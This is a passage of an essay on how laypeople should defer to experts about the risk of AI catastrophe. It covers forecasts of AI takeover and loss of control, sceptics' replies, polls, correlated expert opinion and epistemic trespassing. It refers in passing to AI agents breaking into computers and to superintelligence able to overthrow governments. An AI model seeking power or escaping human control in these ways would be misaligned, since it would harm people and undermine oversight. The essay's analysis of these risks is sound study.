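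He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If humanity gets through the first year, that leaves a risk of

$$1-\frac{0.85}{0.96}\approx 11.5\%$$

for the following two, or about 6% a year. Christiano called the figures subjective and said that he had no model that could make them precise or stable.

In November he told Patel that, if nobody slowed down, there was a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This is consistent with the 4%, because a system able to seize power might not do so. Together, the two figures would imply that if such a system existed, the chance of disaster that year would be roughly one in eight. The comparison is loose, because he gave the figures two months apart and only the later one assumed that nobody would slow down.

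Christiano had already put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so, like Hinton and Bengio before him, he had changed his mind mainly about timing. He was joining OpenAI's board when he wrote the statement, which gave him some reason to be polite about the company. He still wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

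### The sceptics' replies

Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote one of the more careful replies, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted him as a reliable source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. But he doubted that technical staff knew much about the world outside their speciality. He argued that they imagined a war between people and machines without knowing how wars work. He added that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would need some way to kill every person, and that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how it could.

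This argument, like a similar one from superforecasters in 2022, is a strong objection to the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030. It is weaker against Christiano, who wrote about permanent loss of control and said that most people could die. Marcus has also misjudged the pace of AI before, for example over the Millennium Prize problems.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complained that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail, and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking where they came from. Jones was right about the interviews. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor the 10% that Hinton called reasonable on the BBC that week had a published calculation behind it. Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, which goes too far, because AI already does part of the work of AI research. However, nobody has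 shown that AI will improve itself as quickly as Christiano fears.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, many comparisons of machines to people, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or corporate power. But, as they acknowledge, their sample excludes the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate this debate. They also searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the incidents that worried Christiano.

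Officials were more dismissive. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explained that Trump saw AI as a contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible. This is a reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

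### Was it marketing?

Other critics thought the warnings were good for business. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar case in Fortune.

This charge can mean that the speakers do not believe what they say, or that what they say helps the companies whether or not they believe it. The evidence for insincerity is poor. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence months before OpenAI was founded, when he had no model to sell. Coxon told an interviewer that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give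 up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. His statement is less persuasive because he gave up nothing by writing it, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still say so once the shares were on sale.

The idea that warnings help the companies is more plausible. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, ten weeks after its staff had talked about extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away, but companies with fast-growing revenue attract money anyway, so the sale does not show that the warnings brought any in. Amodei, Altman and Musk had also called for slower development in September. If governments had made them slow down, their companies could have lost sales, though a rule that held back every rival would have cost each of them less.

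If the charge of marketing were true, it would be a reason to give executives' warnings less weight, but it would be little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. It would not affect whether Christiano's argument about automated research is sound.

### What Americans made of it

Several pollsters surveyed Americans within weeks of Coxon's resignation. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken online from 13 to 15 September. In the poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. About half believed that AI leaders who gave such warnings were sincere, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

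Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

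CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

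None of this shows that the insiders changed people's minds. The pollsters asked their questions after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computers, and most of the published figures have no earlier result for comparison. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, almost the same share as in March.

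## What the history implies for deferring to experts on new risks

A layperson who asked the best-known authorities about AI danger would have heard different answers in 2015, 2019 and 2023. Nobody yet knows which answer about extinction was right. But events have settled some smaller questions, such as how fast AI would improve, and those results give some idea of which ways of choosing an expert work.

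### How Goldman's five kinds of evidence fared

Novices could learn from the arguments about AI danger even though the machines in dispute did not exist. In 2015 a novice could not tell whether a superintelligent machine would resist control, but anyone who read both sides could see that the sceptics on Ramez Naam's list were mostly answering films about machines becoming conscious rather than Bostrom's argument. By 2019 Yann LeCun was answering Stuart Russell directly, and they had narrowed their disagreement to whether anybody would build a powerful machine that nobody could correct. A novice who followed that exchange would have learned what to watch for, but not how likely it was.

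Counting experts worked badly. Naam and Scott Alexander each found enough researchers who agreed with him to make a list, and the headline on Oren Etzioni's poll was about a threat he had not asked about.

Credentials identified people who knew a lot about neural networks, and readers then trusted them on other matters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later said they had been wrong by decades about when human-level AI would arrive, the question closest to their expertise.

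Experts' interests were easy to discover but were often a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust. A reader who ignored company leaders because they profit from excitement about AI would have dismissed some of the best short-range forecasts. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice cannot detect it by comparing the field's members. His example is a research community that exaggerates its results to win funding. Machine learning may have had the opposite bias in 2015, because its older researchers remembered earlier promises that had failed and had reason to avoid grand predictions.

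Track records helped most in deciding whom to defer to, but only on the pace of AI progress. They showed that nearly everyone had underestimated that pace and that AI experts had been less wrong than superforecasters, but they did not show who was right about the long run.

### Three simple rules

Most people will not weigh five kinds of evidence. They are more likely to pick a group and believe it. The table shows what they would have concluded by following three such rules.

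| Rule | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most eminent deep learning figures | Superhuman AI is far away, and a few people should study the risk | Much the same; LeCun thought the risk small and Bengio saw no reason to panic | Hinton and Bengio warned of extinction; LeCun disagreed |
| Trust the survey median for an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% (from 2016) | 2% | 5% |
| Trust AI safety researchers | Probably not soon, but start work now | Start work now | Start work urgently; estimates ran from a few per cent to nearly 100% |

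The survey figure for 2015 makes the rule look better than it should, because AI Impacts did not ask its question until 2016. A reader in 2015 would have had to use Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

The first rule, following the three pioneers, would have changed a reader's view the most. The reader would have been fairly relaxed until the spring of 2023 and would then have had to choose between them. A reader who followed the third rule and trusted "AI safety researchers" would have received steady advice, but would still have had to decide which researchers to trust because their estimates of the risk differed widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI and did as much as Bostrom to develop the argument, put the risk at around 50% in the early 2010s and near 100% in 2022. Joseph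 Carlsmith put it at about 5% in 2021.

The survey median hardly moved, which makes it look like the safest choice. But a large survey is steady partly because individual mistakes cancel out, and shared mistakes do not. Suppose each researcher's estimate contains a shared error $b$ and a personal error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the personal errors are independent. The average of $n$ estimates then has an expected squared error of

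$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Surveying more people reduces only random error. If the whole profession overrates or underrates the danger by the same amount, a survey of thousands will reproduce that error precisely, year after year. Consistent results over time therefore don't show that the estimate is accurate.

There was one good reason for the median not to change, which is that the question was premised on high-level machine intelligence arriving. The safety researchers' advice stayed the same for a similar reason. It rested on a general argument about goals and power, and for years no system was capable enough to test it. In both cases, the lack of change is consistent with the view being right, but also with people not having reconsidered it.

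It was reasonable for the first rule's answer to change, because Hinton and Bengio had seen new evidence. The mistake was to treat their earlier calm as settled knowledge. If one has to pick a winner, it is the safety researchers' practical advice, because most of the field later agreed with it. The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety work rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. These figures show only agreement, however, and agreement has to be counted carefully.

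### How many opinions are 350 signatures?

The one-sentence statement on extinction had about 350 signatories when it came out in May 2023, but they were not 350 independent witnesses.

The formula that reduced 241 language models to about two shows how much this matters. *The Phases of Hierarchy*, a paper on how groups of agents reach decisions, derives it from the variance of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) starts with $n$ opinions that each have variance $v$, where any two have an average correlation of $r$. Their average has variance

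$$\frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

An average of $m$ independent opinions has variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation r of 0.2, 350 signatories are equivalent to 350 divided by 70.8, or about 4.9, independent experts. Adding more signatories cannot raise that number above $1/r$, which here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) found the same ceiling of $1/r$ for experts who state probabilities.

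Sceptics' views should be discounted in the same way. The table applies this discount to four lists, including one of the 74 fellows who, by Etzioni's count, put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

| List | If r = 0.05 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's 4 sceptics | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Alexander's 10 researchers | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Etzioni's 74 fellows | 15.9 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
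| 350 signatories | 19.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the signatories outnumber Naam's sceptics by about two to one, instead of nearly ninety to one, and are level with Etzioni's fellows. But 0.2 is an assumption. Measuring the correlation would require many questions with known answers, to see how often the same experts were wrong together. Forecasts of next year's test scores could supply such questions, but forecasts of extinction can't. The correlation may also differ between groups, so readers can get any result they want by assuming a high one only for the side they dislike.

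People probably give more similar answers when they can see one another's. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which seeing one another's predictions made group members' predictions more alike and could make the group less accurate. An open letter shows each new signatory who has already signed.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and a majority vote can behave differently. Suppose each of the 350 experts is right 70% of the time. On one question in five they all copy a single colleague, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two experts' answers is then 0.2. The majority is almost certain to be right when the experts judge independently, and is right 70% of the time when they copy. Overall it is right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority of five independent experts. The effective number can therefore understate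 how reliable a majority vote is. But the remaining 6% error rate comes entirely from the questions on which the experts copy, so adding experts will not reduce it.

Unanimity is less reassuring when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their answers were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that drove their answers, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

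Goldman holds that blind followers add no evidence beyond their leader's opinion. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this is not always true. It can fail, for example, because followers choose their leader. If sensible people chose to follow Hinton because they had checked his earlier work, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they never examined his argument about AI.

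Goldman also allows for a middle case that fits AI well. A second expert may hear the first one's reasons, look for objections the first had missed, and agree only after answering them. The second opinion then adds some evidence, even though it began with the first. A signatory who had tried for a month to refute Hinton would add much stronger evidence than one who trusted him, but readers can't tell from the signatures which is which.

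### What a public change of mind is worth

Many people took AI danger seriously only when Hinton did. It is reasonable to give extra weight to someone who argues against his own earlier position, because he has to give up some pride to do so and shows that evidence can change his mind. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written critically about arguments for AI risk, made a similar point in 2022 in reflections on his own essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He wrote that people who pioneer an idea may be attached to it, whereas those who first dismiss it and later accept it have given at least a little evidence of open-mindedness. His example was Holden Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed fears about AI, came to share them, and then wrote an analysis of his earlier mistake.

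Reporters may prefer stories about scientists who dramatically change their minds, since an unchanged opinion is rarely news. This is more a plausible guess than a measured fact, but it could greatly affect how much weight a reversal deserves as evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader in early 2023 gave a 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years. Suppose also that an eminent researcher who had expected it much later had a 30% chance of having already changed his mind if it was that close, and a 10% chance if it was not. If the reader had chosen Hinton in advance as the person to watch, his reversal would triple the odds and raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 56%.

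Now suppose instead that newspapers were watching 20 such researchers and would report whichever one changed his mind. The chance of at least one reversal would be

$$1-0.7^{20}\approx 99.9\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%,$$

depending on whether human-level AI was close. A reader who learned only that some famous scientist had reversed himself should move from 30% to about 33%.

Hinton's case is closer to the first calculation, because journalists had been calling him a godfather of AI since 2019 and so did not single him out for changing his mind. Bengio's reversal is further evidence, but weaker than an independent one would be, because he credited Hinton with part of his reasoning. It was therefore reasonable in May 2023 to change one's view a good deal on how soon such machines might come. There was less reason to change it on whether people could control them, because there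 Hinton mostly repeated an argument that Russell had been making for years.

A reader who wants to avoid relying on the press's selection can list ten respected experts now, some worried and some not, and check each year what all ten think.

### When a question belongs to no field

Philosophers writing about experts since Goldman disagree about what to do when experts speak on subjects outside their training. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) calls this trespassing. Ballantyne's best-known case is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who came to insist that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

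Most trespassing is harder to notice, because many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which takes geologists, climate scientists and oceanographers as well as fossil experts to answer. Few questions are more hybridized than how likely an AI catastrophe is. Hawking trespassed when he answered it in 2014, and so did Hinton in 2023. So did the researchers from Bengio's own institute when they replied with arguments about mines and power stations.

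Experts who make claims outside their own field might offer three defences: the other field has nothing relevant to add, evidence from their own field settles the matter, or their skills carry over. Ballantyne, who calls such experts trespassers, thinks they can rarely rely on any of these. People who cite a Turing Award in support of a view about extinction are using the third defence, which he answers with experiments on learning. Schoolboys who had been taught how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Skills carry over less well the more the new setting differs from the old one, and predicting how governments and armies will respond to AI is very different from training a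 network.

Ballantyne concludes that experts who judge questions outside their field should learn the other field or give up their confident answers, though they may keep investigating. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes a gentler rule from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners may take it for expert testimony. Bengio did so in June 2023, when he wrote that estimating the risk required background in several fields, but reporters who introduced him as a godfather of AI were less careful to qualify his expertise.

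Ballantyne's rule is hard to apply to AI because the question of extinction belongs to no single field. If everyone who discusses it is a trespasser, the rule lowers our confidence in all of them and does not help us choose between them. The economist Noah Smith also objects, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, that somebody has to draw the boundaries between fields. Bostrom is the trespasser if machine learning researchers draw them, and LeCun is if people who study catastrophic risk do. Amba Kak made much the same complaint about the open letters of 2023.

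Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions. As a partial reply, he suggests that they work with colleagues from those fields, who can test their conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* attempts this, but on loss of control its writers could still do little more than list what different experts believed.

### How much one's own opinion should count

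Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argues for an extreme form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He says you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally well-placed person, and almost none when experts disagree with you.

Lewis's argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After a full discussion, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A third person who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since holding one of the two opinions gives neither of them a reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken.

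Modest people can mislead one another, though. Suppose Beatrice announces that she has moved from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, a third equal who privately thinks 40%, averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. The average of the three original opinions is only 53%, because Charlie has counted part of Adam's view twice. Lewis's remedy is for people to report the probability that seems right to them before they allow for other people's views, separately from what they believe all things considered. This distinction may explain some confusing figures. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Hinton's independent personal assessment is that AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, yet in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was reasonable. The two figures can both be honest if the lower one allows for the views of colleagues who disagree.

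Lewis discusses several objections to his view. One is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. Another objection is that modest people recognise new truths late. In the discussion below the essay, he credited the online community around Yudkowsky with one big win against received opinion, on AI. A strictly modest reader in 2015 would have missed it. Lewis answers that mavericks are wrong more often than they are right. That is true, and it is a good reason to leave dissent to others.

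A more damaging objection is that modesty works only after someone has decided who the experts are. A modest reader in 2015 could have deferred to people who trained neural networks, people who wrote AI textbooks, or MIRI, and each choice would have led to different beliefs. Lewis concedes that picking the right group can require so much judgement about the subject that it starts to resemble thinking for oneself.

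The website for *If Anyone Builds It* recommends that readers look at both sides' arguments and decide for themselves, on the grounds that the quality of the arguments is mostly evident. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* gives this advice some indirect support. It cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices.

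But if experts do little better than chance, there is no reason to expect a novice to do better. In the forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both easily beat educated members of the public, which also counts against the claim here. It is also hard to judge an argument after hearing only one side. Lewis describes a student who takes one economics course, finds what looks like a decisive case against the minimum wage, and does not wonder why economists who know that argument are still divided. Someone who has just read about Russell's coffee-fetching robot is in the same position, since LeCun knew that argument and did not change his mind. So is someone who has just read that machines will always need people to run the power stations, an argument that Hinton knew and that did not change his mind either.

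### Deferring to the person who thought of it first

Garfinkel wrote his essay to argue against giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight, though Yudkowsky is an obvious candidate for deference because he had probably spent more time on the subject than anyone else. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular machines to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to destroy humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI by about 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he argued that a few programmers in a basement with modest computers could have the decisive insight, but progress since then has taken enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel saw in this record a habit of dramatic and overconfident prediction. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

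He acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples, and later that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much to defer. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a more fundamental objection in the comments on the essay. Ngo argued that this method favours cautious thinkers over original ones, because people who never make bold claims have no embarrassing record. He thought a mixed record came with working on a new subject, and that the main use of deference was to learn which ideas to take seriously. By that standard, Ngo argued, Yudkowsky had done extremely well, because the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

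Another participant answered that the exact numbers can matter a great deal to someone dividing money between the two dangers. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it does so in more than half of cases.

Ngo and Garfinkel were right about different things. Yudkowsky's record was a good reason to read his arguments early, but not to adopt his probabilities. As Garfinkel pointed out, the first person to take a dismissed idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

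### Matching the expert to the question

Lewis suggests a better rule, which is to work out for yourself how the parts of a question fit together and then defer to experts on each part. Suppose someone had asked, before there were rockets, whether space travel was possible. Astronomers would have seemed the natural experts. They knew how much acceleration it would take, and rocket scientists agreed with them. But the answer depended on whether an engine could produce that much acceleration, and astronomers had no special knowledge of engines.

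The question of AI danger divides in the same way:

- On speed, it makes sense to combine AI researchers, company insiders and forecasters, and then move their dates somewhat earlier, because most of them have been too slow. In the 2022 tournament, taking everyone's median improved accuracy more than choosing the better group would have.
- On control, the people to ask are those who have worked on the problem, mainly AI safety researchers and specialists in computer security. A distinguished conference author who has never met the main argument is not a strong witness either way. Safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, so their explanations and experiments deserve more trust than their percentages.
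- On the overall chance of catastrophe, there is nobody to defer to. A reader has to combine the first two answers with what biologists, soldiers and political scientists know, and should end up with a wide range.
- On what to do, experts can estimate what a precaution would cost and whether it would work. How much risk to accept is for everyone to decide.

A reader following this rule in 2015 would have concluded that human-level AI was probably decades away but might come sooner, that nobody knew how to control it, and that some early research was worth funding. The conclusions would have been much the same in 2019. By 2023 the estimate of when it would arrive would have changed sharply, in line with the evidence, while the conclusion about control would have hardly changed because the evidence on it hardly had. The rule does better than any of the three simple rules, but it is easy in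 2026 to design a rule that does well on the questions of 2015.

Ballantyne doubts that splitting a question always works. A philosopher who stops judging whether people are free might turn to a narrower question, such as whether freedom is compatible with physical causes determining everything. But that question is also hybridized, because philosophers' experiments on people's intuitions about free will bear on it, as do questions in the philosophy of science about laws of nature. He does allow experts to make conditional claims, of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Bengio's 2023 calculation had this form. It showed what would follow from a reader's estimates of human malice and society's defences, so Bengio did not need to be an authority on either.

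The rule gives no clear answer on whether AI that does AI research will make progress explosive. The speed of progress also determines how much time people would have to solve the problem of control. Machine learning researchers know which experiments produce improvements. Company insiders can see how much of the research their models already do. Economists who study innovation know how often a faster step in a process is held up by a slower one, such as the supply of chips.

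In interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held in 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. A rule of deferring to experts does not settle which group to believe. Company leaders' good forecasts are only weak grounds for preferring the company researchers, because those forecasts were about a trend already under way, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research. Paul Christiano, who was as well qualified as anyone, called the evidence very uncertain.

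Lewis suggests looking at how experts' views shift when two groups of them talk to each other. If economists became more worried after seeing the companies' internal data, or insiders became calmer after learning some economics, an outsider would have a reason to favor one group's view. The companies could also measure how much AI speeds up their research and publish the result. Until they do, a reader can plan for the possibility of explosive progress without adopting anyone's probability for it.
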